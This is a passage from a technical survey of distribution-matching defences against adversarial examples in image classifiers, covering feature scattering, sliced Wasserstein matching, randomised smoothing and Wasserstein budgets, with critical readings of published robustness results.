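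Any method that matches neighbourhoods should also beat simply matching the features of the image and its adversarial example. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains an auto-encoder that processes images before they reach a large pre-trained model. The training loss is lower when an image and its adversarial example have similar features, relative to the features of other images. The paper proves, without using neighbourhoods, that this loss limits how much an attack can increase the classification loss, provided that the classification loss is Lipschitz in the features.

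### Patches inside the two images

Two distributions with different shapes can also come from inside the images. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense*, cut each image into small patches and treat the patches as equally likely points. With patches $u_i$ from $x$ and $v_i$ from $x'$, the internal Wasserstein distance is

$$W_1\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\delta_{u_i},\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\delta_{v_i}\Big),$$

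where $\delta_u$ is a point mass at $u$ and the cost of moving one patch to another is the sum of the absolute differences between their pixel values. The positions of the patches don't matter. Swapping the left and right halves of an image gives a distance of zero if no patch straddles the cut, even though almost every pixel value may change. The pixel-mass distance of Wong and colleagues would be positive, because brightness has to travel across the image.

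Wang and colleagues argue that the distance captures similarity of meaning. For example, a photograph of a volcano may turn into one with several volcanoes of different sizes, and a person would still call it a volcano. But shuffling the patches at random can also give a distance of zero, even though the result may be unrecognisable. Comparing patches at several scales makes this less likely, since large patches preserve more of the arrangement.

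The attack relies on a dual formula for $W_1$, the largest value of $\mathbb{E}[g(u)]-\mathbb{E}[g(v)]$ over all functions $g$ with Lipschitz constant 1. For each image, it trains a generator network and a critic network that plays the role of $g$:

1. The generator turns the image and some random noise into a candidate adversarial example.
2. The critic learns to give high scores to patches of the original and low scores to patches of the candidate.
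3. The generator learns to raise both the critic's score and the classifier's loss.
4. The algorithm repeats this for 2,000 iterations at each scale, from coarse to fine.

Nothing forces the result to stay within a given distance, although Wang and colleagues measured internal distances close to zero on average. To improve the attack, they give the critic a PGD example in place of the original image, so PGD may account for some of the attack's success.

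On ten classes of ImageNet, the attack fooled a PGD-trained ResNet-101 on 91.55% of images. An attack that deforms images succeeded on 79.77%, one that moves pixel mass on 21.39%, and FGSM on 9.53%. The attacks used different budgets, and FGSM was limited to a radius of only 2/255, so we can't tell from these success rates which attack searches best.

The defence trains the classifier on clean images and on the generator's output. Training a generator for every image would take too long, so a single generator serves the whole training set. The results for a ResNet-101 were:

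| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | Internal Wasserstein attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 69.2% | 40.8% | 5.0% |
| TRADES | 70.0% | 41.6% | not given |
| Internal Wasserstein defence | 71.8% | 43.2% | 5.4% |

All the accuracies are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests a test set of 500 images. If so, the lead over TRADES under AutoAttack is eight images. Against its own attack, the defence is hardly better than PGD training. Wang and colleagues explain that one shared generator cannot reproduce attacks tailored to each image. The defence also runs PGD on the images before they enter the generator, which is probably why the classifier resists ordinary $L_\infty$ attacks at all.

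### How much two Gaussian clouds overlap

Wasserstein distances measure how far mass has to move, while other distances measure how much two distributions overlap. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to an image and to an adversarial example at a Euclidean distance of $s = 0.5$, the KL divergence between the two resulting distributions, which *CLIPure* (2025) also uses, is $s^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions can assign to the same event, is $2\Phi(s/(2\sigma))-1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

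| Noise $\sigma$ | $W_2$ | KL divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.20 |

More noise makes the clouds harder to tell apart but leaves $W_2$ unchanged. The figures are the same in one dimension as in 3,072, because the clouds differ only along the direction of the shift.

Randomised smoothing uses this overlap to make a classifier provably robust. A smoothed classifier labels many noisy copies of its input and returns the most common label. At $\sigma=0.5$, the probability of any event differs by at most 0.38 between the two clouds, and this includes the event that a given network labels a noisy copy "cat". If 90% of the noisy copies of $x$ get the label "cat", at least 52% of the noisy copies of $x'$ do too, so the smoothed classifier returns "cat" for both. Unlike the Lipschitz bound, this guarantee requires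 no knowledge of the network.

Using the Gaussian form gives a better bound. Among all the sets of images that have a probability of 0.9 under the first cloud, the one with the lowest probability under the second is a half-space perpendicular to the shift. Its probability there is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.9)-s/\sigma)=0.61$. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the two most common labels at $x$, the same reasoning shows that the answer cannot change within the radius

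$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

With $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.64. In practice, a lower estimate of $p_A$ and an upper estimate of $p_B$, both computed from samples, replace the exact values.

The guarantee is much weaker for the usual $L_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10. A corner of the ball of radius 8/255 is a Euclidean distance of 1.74 from the image, so the total variation between the clouds rises to 0.92. The network would have to give the same answer for about 99.97% of the noisy copies to guarantee that answer at the corner.

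### Training on noisy copies of an adversarial example

A guaranteed answer can still be wrong. This is the starting point of Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, who want a guarantee about the average loss of a smoothed classifier. Their method, noisy adversarial learning, searches for a point $x'$ whose whole noisy neighbourhood has a high loss:

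$$\phi_\lambda(x)=\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ell(x'+z)-\lambda\|x'+z-x\|^2\big],\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I).$$

The adversary chooses only the centre of the cloud, so the cloud cannot collapse to a point. In the main experiments, the algorithm takes four ascent steps per image, averaging the gradient over four noise draws at each step. It then trains the classifier on four noisy copies of the final point and adds noise again at test time.

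The certificate covers every data distribution that results from moving the images and then adding the noise, as long as its average squared transport cost from the original data is at most $\rho$. The expected loss under any such distribution is at most

$$\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_x[\phi_\lambda(x)].$$

This bound follows from the dual form of WDRO and holds for any value of the dual multiplier. Yang and colleagues also prove that, at the same budget, adding noise does not increase the worst-case loss. But the noise uses up part of the budget, so the loss may be lower only because the adversary is weaker.

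In high dimensions, the noise alone can use up the transport budget. The expected squared length of the noise is $D\sigma^2$, which is 30.7 on CIFAR-10 at the paper's standard deviation of 0.1. Yang and colleagues define their radius as the square root of the average transport cost, including the noise, so it should be at least 5.5. They report 0.92, so the published radius must leave out the noise. If the certificate used a budget of $0.92^2$, no noisy distribution would be close enough to a finite training set to be covered.

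Computing $\phi_\lambda$ is another problem, because gradient ascent is only guaranteed to find the maximum if the objective is concave. Smoothing helps, since averaging over noise limits the curvature of the loss even in networks with kinks. For a loss between 0 and $M$, the paper's curvature bound guarantees concavity if $\lambda$ exceeds $M/\sigma^2$, which is 100 when $M=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$. The CIFAR-10 experiments use values of $\lambda$ between 0.25 and 5. At these values, gradient ascent may underestimate $\phi_\lambda$, in which case the computed value is not a valid upper bound.

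The reported accuracy looks impressive. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method reached 66.9% under 20-step PGD at an $L_2$ radius of 0.92, with 85.4% on clean images. TRADES reached 50.4%, and STN, which trains on noisy images without an attack, reached 32.5%. Several other results make the lead doubtful:

- The PGD-trained baseline had a robust accuracy of only 0.9%, which suggests that something was wrong with its training.
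- At a radius of 1, the paper gives 64.7% in one table and 39.2% in another for the same noise level, price and number of steps. The second table uses the checkpoint with the best clean accuracy.
- A network trained with a lower price reached 76.2% at a radius of 1.53, only four points below its clean accuracy. Such a small drop is a reason to suspect gradient masking.

Attacks transferred from other networks did less damage than direct ones, which is reassuring, but the paper has no results under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. It is the share of test images that a smoothed classifier labels correctly with a radius $R$ at least as large as the attack's. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the method's certified accuracy was about the same as STN's or slightly lower. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty weight,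 which they had carried over from MNIST.

### An adversary that chooses among clouds

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* generalises the adversary's choice. Each image $x$ comes with a set $U(x)$ of distributions, and the loss of a classifier $h$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{u\in U(x)}\;\Pr_{v\sim u}\big(h(v)\ne y\big)\Big].$$

If $U(x)$ contains a point mass at every point of the epsilon-ball, this is the ordinary error rate under attack. If $U(x)$ instead contains a Gaussian around each of those points, the adversary moves the image and the defender then adds noise, as in randomised smoothing.

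The main theorem concerns how many examples a learner needs when there are two classes and each set contains at most $k$ distributions. The answer depends on the VC dimension of the class of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. The learner draws $n$ clean examples and $m$ samples from each of their distributions, then picks the classifier with the lowest measured loss. To get within an error $a$ of the true loss for every classifier in the class, with probability at least $1-q$, it is enough to have

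$$n=O\Big(\frac{1}{a^2}\Big[\mathrm{VC}\,\log\frac{mk}{a}+\log\frac1q\Big]\Big),\qquad m=\Omega\Big(\frac{1}{a^2}\log\frac1a\Big).$$

A finite VC dimension is therefore enough for learning. By contrast, the paper cites earlier work showing that a learner restricted to a class of finite VC dimension can fail against pointwise attacks with arbitrary sets of perturbations. $n$ depends only logarithmically on the number of distributions, but the learner still has to draw $nmk$ perturbed samples. For an error of 0.05, $m$ is about 1,200 before constants. The VC dimension of a modern image network is far larger than the number of CIFAR-10 images, so the theorem has little bearing on such networks in practice.

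The set of distributions in randomised smoothing is infinite, so the paper extends the theorem to sets that a few representative distributions approximate. If every allowed distribution is within total variation distance $t$ of one of $k$ representatives, the learner can sample from the representatives alone, and the error bound grows from $a$ to $a+t$. For smoothing, the Gaussian around the clean image is the only representative needed.

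For the clouds above, $t$ is 0.38, so a classifier that mislabels 5% of noisy clean images mislabels at most $43\% + a$ of noisy images under attack. The majority vote is wrong on an image only if at least half of its noisy copies are mislabelled, so its error rate could be up to twice the error rate on noisy copies. The per-image radius of randomised smoothing is much more informative, because it uses the classifier's confidence on each image.

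The experiments test the paper's method for removing randomness on networks with random filters, and don't train on clouds of this kind. A vote over 11 networks with fixed filters reached 66.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.91% for a vote over 30 fresh draws. Both votes were less accurate under plain PGD, with 63.02% for the fixed filters. AutoAttack should normally be the stronger attack, so it probably wasn't adapted to the vote.

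### Recent methods

Very few methods from 2025 or 2026, if any, directly match a cloud around an image with a cloud around its adversarial example. The closest older method, by Dong, Qu and colleagues (2024), matches predictions and channel statistics across two clouds of features.

The nearest recent method compares a cloud with a single point. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average an encoder's features over Gaussian noise around the adversarial example and compare the average with the clean feature. Let $f$ be the encoder, with outputs of length 1, and $\hat f(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(x+z)]$ its smoothed version. They define the score

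$$S=\tfrac12\big(1+\mathbb{E}[\cos(f(x+z),f(x))]\big),$$

which is 1 if noise never changes the direction of the clean image's feature. For any $x'$ within a Euclidean distance $s$ of $x$, if $\Phi^{-1}(S)>s/\sigma$, then

$$\cos\big(\hat f(x'),f(x)\big)\;\ge\;2\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(S)-s/\sigma\big)-1.$$

This is the earlier smoothing argument, applied to similarity to the clean feature instead of the probability of a label. If the shift and the standard deviation are both 0.5, an average similarity of 0.9 under noise gives $S=0.95$ and guarantees a similarity of at least 0.48 under attack.

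Most encoders are sensitive to noise, so Xia and colleagues train a denoiser to go before the encoder and a small correction network to go after it, leaving the encoder unchanged. They report better performance under attack for several models that process both images and text. The guarantee covers only the average feature, so it doesn't limit how widely the features of individual noisy copies vary.

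Other related methods compare different objects. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) uses optimal transport to match image features to text descriptions of the classes. *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (2025) studies the means and standard deviations of the features of many images, and finds that they vary less from image to image after an attack. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) attacks two augmented versions of one image and trains the network to make similar predictions for both. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues move the whole training distribution.

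Research on image purification gives a reason to doubt that matching distributions is enough. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) adds noise to an attacked image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. It justifies this with a theorem that the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and adversarial images never rises as noise is added. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) used a standard distance based on network features and confirmed that purification brings the two distributions closer. But across purification methods and noise levels, a smaller distance did not consistently go with higher robustness.

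Purification moved individual images further from their originals. In one setting, it raised the average Euclidean distance to the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64. Much of the apparent robustness came from gradient masking caused by the random noise. The method's original evaluation on CIFAR-10 gave a robust accuracy of 70.64%. In later work that Liu and Wei cite, stronger attacks reduced this to about 46%, and controlling the randomness reduced it to 16.8%.

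## Matching batches of clean and adversarial images in feature space

Batch methods use the distribution already formed by the images in a training step, so they don't need artificial noise to create one. The network maps the clean and perturbed batches to two sets of features, and the method measures the distance between their distributions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that the Carlini-Wagner attack, which is designed to raise a wrong class's score above the correct one's, shifts both the mean and the standard deviation of the feature distribution on CIFAR-10.

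The coupling used in this distance may pair a perturbed image with the clean version of a different image. This is the main weakness of batch matching, as well as the main advantage its supporters see in it.

### Feature scattering

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, use the distance between the clouds to choose the perturbations. They wanted to avoid label leaking, in which a perturbation computed from the correct label carries a trace of that label and the network learns to read the trace instead of the image. Their search therefore uses no labels. One training step goes as follows:

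1. Move each image to a random point in its epsilon-ball.
2. Pass the clean and the perturbed batch through the network and record the raw class scores of every image. These are the features, and every image has the same weight.
3. Compute the cost of pairing each clean image with each perturbed image.
4. Find a cheap coupling of the two batches with the Sinkhorn iteration.
5. Compute the gradient of the total cost with respect to every pixel value in the perturbed batch, move each value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the cost, and clip it to the ball.
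6. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy on the perturbed images, now using their labels.

Write $z_i$ for the scores of clean image $i$ and $z'_j$ for those of perturbed image $j$. The cost is the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two score vectors, and the distance between the batches is the cost of the cheapest coupling $\gamma$:

$$c_{ij}=1-\frac{z_i\cdot z'_j}{\|z_i\|\,\|z'_j\|},\qquad \mathcal D=\min_\gamma\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,c_{ij}.$$

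With the coupling held fixed, the gradient for perturbed image $j$ is $\sum_i\gamma_{ij}\nabla c_{ij}$. Step 5 therefore pushes each perturbed image away from the clean images that the coupling pairs it with. If the coupling pairs every perturbed image with its own original, the sum has one term and the images don't interact.

The Sinkhorn iteration adds some interaction between images by spreading out the coupling. Zhang and Wang weight its entropy term by 0.01. Suppose a batch has two images, and the transport cost is 0 for pairing each with its own original and 0.01 for pairing it with the other original. The iteration then sends 27% of each image's mass to the other image. If the second cost is 0.5, the share is below $10^{-21}$. The images that interact are therefore mostly those whose scores already point in nearly the same direction, usually images of the same class.

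The search also uses some label information indirectly, because if the network classifies an image correctly, turning its scores away from their clean direction usually lowers the score of the correct class.

In feature scattering, the search for perturbations raises $\mathcal D$, the distance between the clean and adversarial batches in feature space, while the weight update lowers the cross-entropy. Because the two steps optimise different objectives, this is not a minimax game like PGD training. The weight update reduces $\mathcal D$ only indirectly, by training the network to give perturbed images their correct labels.

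### An attack that swaps two images

Suppose a batch contains an image of a cat with scores $(5,0)$ for the classes cat and truck, and an image of a truck with scores $(0,5)$. An attack changes the cat's scores to $(0,5)$ and the truck's to $(5,0)$, so the network misclassifies both images. But the clean and perturbed batches contain the same two points in feature space, so the distance between them is zero.

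This attack is no better for the search in feature scattering than leaving both images unchanged, because both give a distance of zero. If the two score vectors turn towards each other at the same rate, the distance rises to 0.29 when they meet at $45$ degrees, on the decision boundary, and then falls back to zero. Along this path the search would stop at the boundary, before the predictions change.

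An attacker at test time doesn't have to arrange a swap, because each image can be attacked separately. But training may never include a damaging perturbation if its features land among those of another class in the batch. The shifts that Wang, Zhou and colleagues measured indicate that real attacks are rarely exact swaps, so the distance usually retains some information.

The example is an extreme case of a general inequality. For any two batches of $N$ images,

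$$W_1\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i}\delta_{z'_i},\;\frac1N\sum_{i}\delta_{z_i}\Big)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i}\|z'_i-z_i\|.$$

The left side is the distance between the pooled clouds, and the right side is the average image-by-image displacement. Pairing every perturbed image with its own original is a permitted coupling, so the minimum over all couplings cannot be larger. Liu and colleagues discuss this gap in a supplement to their theorem on feature robustness and attribute it to the freedom to pair perturbed images with originals other than their own.

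The two sides are equal if every perturbed feature is still closer to its own original than to any other clean feature. Re-matching therefore makes a difference only when an attack has moved a feature closer to another image's clean feature than to its own. This may be desirable within a class, since a cat whose features move to where another cat's were is still a cat, but re-matching across classes hides the moves that cause errors.

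Because of the direction of the inequality, an adversary that raises the pooled distance must eventually raise the average displacement too. Feature scattering therefore searches for perturbations that move features, although it misses some. But a defender can lower the pooled distance and still leave the average displacement large.

### Feature scattering under stronger attacks

On CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10 network, Zhang and Wang originally reported 90.0% clean accuracy and 70.5% under 20-step PGD, compared with 85.7% and 44.9% for PGD training. A 100-step PGD attack using a margin loss instead of cross-entropy reduced their network's accuracy to 60.6%, still 15 points above PGD training.

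Dong and colleagues tested feature scattering as a baseline for ADT. The network trained with it had an accuracy of 70.85% under 20-step PGD and 58.46% under the margin attack, but 37.45% under the attack that pushes an image's features towards those of an image from another class. A PGD-trained network had an accuracy of 50.46% under the same attack. The feature-scattering network classified 37.40% of test images correctly under all six attacks, so the other five attacks together caused it to misclassify only five more images.

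Later tests agree. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Model Robustness with Latent Distribution Locally and Globally*, list results for AutoAttack and for RayS, an attack that observes only the predicted class and uses no gradients:

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean | PGD-100, margin loss | RayS | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.14% | 50.60% | 50.70% | 44.04% |
| PGD training with early stopping | 85.34% | 58.00% | 58.60% | 53.42% |
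| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 57.30% | 53.08% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 44.50% | 36.64% |

RayS is slightly weaker than the margin attack against the first three models. Against feature scattering, it is 16 points stronger than the margin attack and 26 points stronger than 20-step PGD. Such a large lead for an attack that doesn't use gradients is strong evidence of gradient masking. Under AutoAttack, feature scattering is about seven points worse than ordinary PGD training, which it was meant to improve on.

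Several of the original results already pointed in this direction:

- On SVHN, raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 reduced accuracy from 62.9% to 52.0%, so the shorter attack had not converged.
- On CIFAR-100, replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss reduced accuracy under 100 steps from 46.2% to 30.6%. For PGD training the same change made less than a point of difference.
- A network trained on uniformly random perturbations, with all other settings the same, kept 29.9% under 20-step PGD and 18.3% under 100 steps.

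The third result is the most revealing, since random noise should give almost no protection at this radius. One of the shared settings probably made the attacks less effective. The most likely cause is label smoothing with a strength of 0.5, which moves about half of the target probability from the correct class to the others. This may flatten the loss around each image without moving the decision boundary farther from it.

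*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and Bailey, 2020) describes a different reason the margin loss can fail. The loss is the difference between two class scores, and if the gradient of one score dominates, it can pull the attack in a poor direction. Ma and colleagues first attack the two terms separately. Six of the 17 defences they examined were susceptible, and the new attack lowered their measured robustness by a further 2%. An effect of this size could explain only a small part of the 21-point gap between the margin attack and the feature attack.

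Zhang and Wang had checked for gradient masking with adversarial examples made on other networks. Their network correctly classified 89.0% of the examples made on an undefended network and 81.6% of those made on a second network trained with feature scattering. On their project page, *Feature Scattering Adversarial Training*, they cite these black-box results as evidence that the improvement does not come from gradient masking. But attacks on an undefended network often fail to transfer to adversarially trained ones, and a second network trained the same way may have equally misleading gradients. Zhang and Wang do not seem to have published a reply to the later evaluations.

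The swap example suggests a second explanation for the failure, which is that the feature attack makes moves towards another class and the scattering search gives too little weight to such moves. The evidence doesn't distinguish this explanation from gradient masking. AutoAttack does about as much damage without targeting the features of other images, so masking alone may explain the failure.

### Sliced Wasserstein matching with Jacobian regularisation

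Another approach still generates perturbations with PGD, but uses the batch distance as a penalty when updating the weights. Le, Tariq and Woo (2023) call their version OTJR in *Bridging Optimal Transport and Jacobian Regularization by Optimal Trajectory*. The cross-entropy on the PGD examples penalises any errors that the distance does not detect.

OTJR combines two ways of limiting how much an attack changes the scores. For a small perturbation,

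$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx J(x)\,\delta,$$

where $f$ now gives the raw scores and the Jacobian $J(x)$ contains the derivative of every score with respect to every pixel value. A method can reduce the left side by matching clean and adversarial scores, or the right side by shrinking the Jacobian. Computing the whole Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, so earlier methods pick a random direction $v$ in score space and penalise the squared length of the gradient of $v\cdot f(x)$. On average this is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of $J(x)$.

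Le and colleagues match the batches using the sliced Wasserstein distance. Finding the best coupling of two batches takes a lot of computation in many dimensions, but on a line it only requires sorting both sets of numbers and pairing them by rank. Slicing projects the score vectors onto random lines, solves the problem on each line and adds up the results.

Suppose that on one line the clean scores of images A, B and C are 1, 4 and 6, and that the attack moves them to 5, 3 and 7. Sorting both sets of scores pairs B's adversarial 3 with A's clean 1, A's 5 with B's 4, and C's 7 with its own 6, so the average move is 4/3. Returning each image to its own clean score would take an average move of 2.

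The training step is as follows:

1. Run ten steps of PGD on each image separately, using its label.
2. Compute the scores of the clean and adversarial batches.
3. Project both onto $K$ random directions, with $K=32$ on CIFAR-10 and 128 on CIFAR-100, and pair the projections by rank.
4. For each adversarial image, add up the moves that the pairings prescribe along all the directions, and scale the total to length 1. Call the result $\sigma_i$.
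5. Use $\sigma_i$ instead of a random direction in the Jacobian penalty for clean image $i$.
6. Update the weights to lower the loss.

With $a$ and $b$ as weights and $\mathrm{SW}$ for the sliced distance, the loss is

$$\sum_i\Big[\ell\big(f(x'_i),y_i\big)+a\,\big\|\nabla_{x_i}\big(\sigma_i\cdot f(x_i)\big)\big\|^2\Big]+b\,\mathrm{SW}.$$

$\sigma_i$ is meant to make the Jacobian penalty act in the direction in which an attack changes the scores, but it has the same weakness as the pooled distance. In the example, B's adversarial score of 3 should rise to its clean value of 4, yet sorting moves it down to 1. In an exact swap, every prescribed move is zero and $\sigma_i$ is undefined. The displacement $f(x_i)-f(x'_i)$ would give a direction for each image without extra computation. Le and colleagues compared $\sigma_i$ with random directions and found gains of up to 2.5 points under AutoAttack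 when training on clean images, but they did not test the displacement.

The main results are for a WRN-34-10 network, averaged over three runs. The comparison includes adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which penalises the distance between each image's clean and adversarial scores, and Sinkhorn adversarial training, an earlier batch-matching method.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
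|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.54% | 45.77% | 59.77% | 23.28% |
| ALP | 86.63% | 46.28% | 60.61% | 24.57% |
| TRADES | 84.71% | 52.06% | 57.46% | 27.15% |
| Sinkhorn adversarial training | 83.19% | 50.73% | 53.61% | 24.32% |
| Sliced Wasserstein matching alone | 84.26% | 51.97% | 57.69% | 24.35% |
| OTJR | 84.01% | 52.57% | 58.20% | 28.36% |

OTJR shows no sign of the gradient masking that affected feature scattering. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 2.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD, compared with 32 points lower for feature scattering. PGD also succeeds on every image once the radius reaches 128/255, as it should when gradients are not masked.

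However, the gain over the best baseline is small. On CIFAR-10, OTJR leads TRADES by 0.5 points but has 0.7 points less clean accuracy. Single runs with different weights and numbers of directions gave AutoAttack results from 51.8% to 53.0%, a range wider than that lead. On CIFAR-100, OTJR has a more convincing lead of 1.2 points and higher clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, PGD training and OTJR are nearly tied at 8.98% and 8.91%, although OTJR's clean accuracy is four points higher.

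The PGD baseline may also be too weak. Le and colleagues evaluated every network after the last epoch, and long adversarial training often lowers robust accuracy on new images. The early-stopped PGD network in Qian and colleagues' comparison reached 53.42% on CIFAR-10, higher than OTJR's result, though that network may have been larger.

Batch matching without the Jacobian term does no better than TRADES on CIFAR-10 and almost three points worse on CIFAR-100. Adding the term improves the results by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 on CIFAR-100, so most of OTJR's advantage on CIFAR-100 depends on it. Sinkhorn adversarial training didn't converge on CIFAR-100 within 100 epochs, and the table gives its result after 400. Le and colleagues attribute the slow convergence to its entropy term, which blurs the coupling, but their experiments don't isolate that term's effect.

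### A discriminator in place of a transport cost

A batch is a small sample of the data, so its feature clouds can differ by chance. In adversarial training with latent distribution (ATLD), Qian and colleagues try to capture the whole distribution by training a second network, the discriminator, to tell clean features from adversarial ones. Because the discriminator learns from every batch in turn, it can retain information about the full dataset.

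The discriminator's success estimates the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded relative of the KL divergence. In each training step, the algorithm moves every image by $\epsilon$ in the direction that makes the discriminator most likely to classify its features as adversarial. The classifier then learns to label the perturbed images correctly and to make their features indistinguishable from those of clean images, while the discriminator learns to tell the two sets of features apart. The search for perturbations takes a single step and uses no labels, as in feature scattering.

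This comparison also cannot detect exact swaps. If the perturbed features have the same overall distribution as the clean ones, even a perfect discriminator does no better than chance. Qian and colleagues add outputs that predict the class of each feature, because features of many classes form separate clusters and a discriminator may miss some of them. These outputs tie the features to their labels during the weight update, but the search for perturbations still uses only the clean-or-adversarial output.

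At test time, ATLD also changes each input before classifying it, taking one step that makes the discriminator rate the image's features as less adversarial. A variant called ATLD+ halves the step when the discriminator's output is uncertain. With this correction, Qian and colleagues report 70.49% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for ATLD and 70.60% for ATLD+. Both scores would be remarkable for models trained without extra data, since they are only about three points below the top RobustBench entry.

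There are good reasons to doubt these results. On SVHN, ATLD's accuracy is 85.85% on clean images and 89.07% under FGSM, but true robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. The correction seems to raise accuracy on images with the expected kind of perturbation and lower it on others. On CIFAR-100, accuracy falls from 49.77% under the margin attack to 31.09% under AutoAttack, which is only about a point above the best listed model without extra data.

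Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack without adapting it to any particular defence, but a defence that applies a correction at test time should be tested with an adapted attack. Qian and colleagues did try attacking the classifier and the discriminator together. ATLD kept 80.4% accuracy under the combined version of 20-step PGD, slightly more than the 79.48% under ordinary PGD. Because the adapted attack did less damage than the original, this result is weak evidence of robustness. A stronger test would compute gradients through the correction step. Qian and colleagues also evaluated a version without the correction. It generally beat feature scattering, but only under the kinds of attack that feature scattering had already withstood.

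### Keeping track of classes and images

The simplest fix for the swap problem is to compute a separate distance for each class. In the example, the perturbed cat can then match only the clean cat, so the Euclidean distance rises from zero to 7.1. If the distance is zero for every class, the attacked features in each class are a rearrangement of the clean ones, and accuracy under that attack equals clean accuracy. A pooled distance of zero implies only that the network predicts each class equally often before and after the attack.

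Small distances are informative as well. Write $\ell(z,y)$ for the loss at scores $z$, and suppose that it changes by at most $M$ times the distance the scores move. For cross-entropy, $M=\sqrt2$. If class $k$ has $N_k$ images in the batch, the dual formula for $W_1$ gives

$$\frac1N\sum_i\big[\ell(z'_i,y_i)-\ell(z_i,y_i)\big]\;\le\;M\sum_k\frac{N_k}{N}\,W_1^{(k)},$$

where $W_1^{(k)}$ is the distance between the clean and perturbed clouds of that class. In the proof of their theorem, Liu and colleagues derive a similar bound with the average displacement on the right side, which is never smaller. Matching within classes thus retains the useful freedom to re-match images and still limits the damage. The pooled distance gives no such bound, because each class has its own loss function.

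The repair helps less when there are many classes. A batch of 128 images contains about 13 per class on CIFAR-10 but only 1.3 on CIFAR-100, so most CIFAR-100 images have at most one or two possible partners, and the method is close to comparing each image with itself.

A softer option adds a constant to the transport cost whenever a coupling pairs images with different labels. The constant must be large. With a constant of 2 in the Euclidean version of the example, the optimal coupling still pairs across classes, at a cost of 2 per image instead of 7.1. The paired features coincide, so any small movement back towards the correct positions would raise the cost, and the penalty would hold the swapped features in place. The coupling pairs each image within its own class only if the constant exceeds 7.1, and a sufficiently large constant is equivalent to matching within classes. GLOT-DR's global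 term was meant to use labels in this way, although its printed formula assigns zero cost to pairs from different classes.

Pairwise terms, such as those in TRADES and ALP, avoid the problem because they fix in advance which clean image is matched with which adversarial image. In the results of Le and colleagues, neither pairwise nor batch matching is clearly better. Sliced matching alone beats ALP by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10 but is level with TRADES, and on CIFAR-100 it is slightly behind ALP. The losses differ in more than how they pair images, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of re-matching.

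Zhang and Wang varied only the coupling. Accuracy under 100-step PGD on CIFAR-10 was 56.0% when each adversarial image was paired with its own original, 54.7% when it was paired equally with every original, and 68.6% with the Sinkhorn coupling, which uses optimal transport. But AutoAttack reduces the Sinkhorn network's accuracy to 36.64%, so its 12.6-point lead over pairing each image with its own original may reflect better masking rather than better training. The other two networks have no AutoAttack results.

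Liu and colleagues' experiments support a pairwise term in a different setting, where an auto-encoder cleans images for a frozen pre-trained model. On CIFAR-10, an auto-encoder trained only to reproduce its input gave 4.95% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Adding a loss that compares each image's features with those of its adversarial example raised this to 40.31% but lowered clean accuracy from 90.93% to 79.31%. They report 66.05% accuracy under AutoAttack, far higher than under PGD, which suggests that AutoAttack did not work properly on this system.

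## Sharing one Wasserstein budget across the training set

When WDRO uses $W_1$ or $W_2$ instead of $W_\infty$, the images in the training set share one budget, so how far the adversary moves one image depends on how vulnerable the others are.

### Two images and one budget

Suppose the training set has two images and the classifier gets both right. An adversary must move the first image by 2 and the second by 10 to have them misclassified. If each image can move by at most 6, the adversary can change only the first prediction. If the average move can be at most 6, the total budget is 12, which is exactly enough to change both.

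An average limit of 5 allows the two images a total movement of 10. Flipping the first image uses 2 and leaves 8, but flipping the second needs 10. A $W_1$ adversary can then move 80% of the second image's mass by 10 and leave the other 20% where it was. The optimal attack therefore gives the second image a distribution over two points. If the adversary had to move each image as a whole, it could flip only one of them.

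| Adversary's limit | Share of first image flipped | Share of second image flipped | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on each image | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Average of 6 ($W_1$) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of 5 ($W_1$) | 100% | 80% | 90% |
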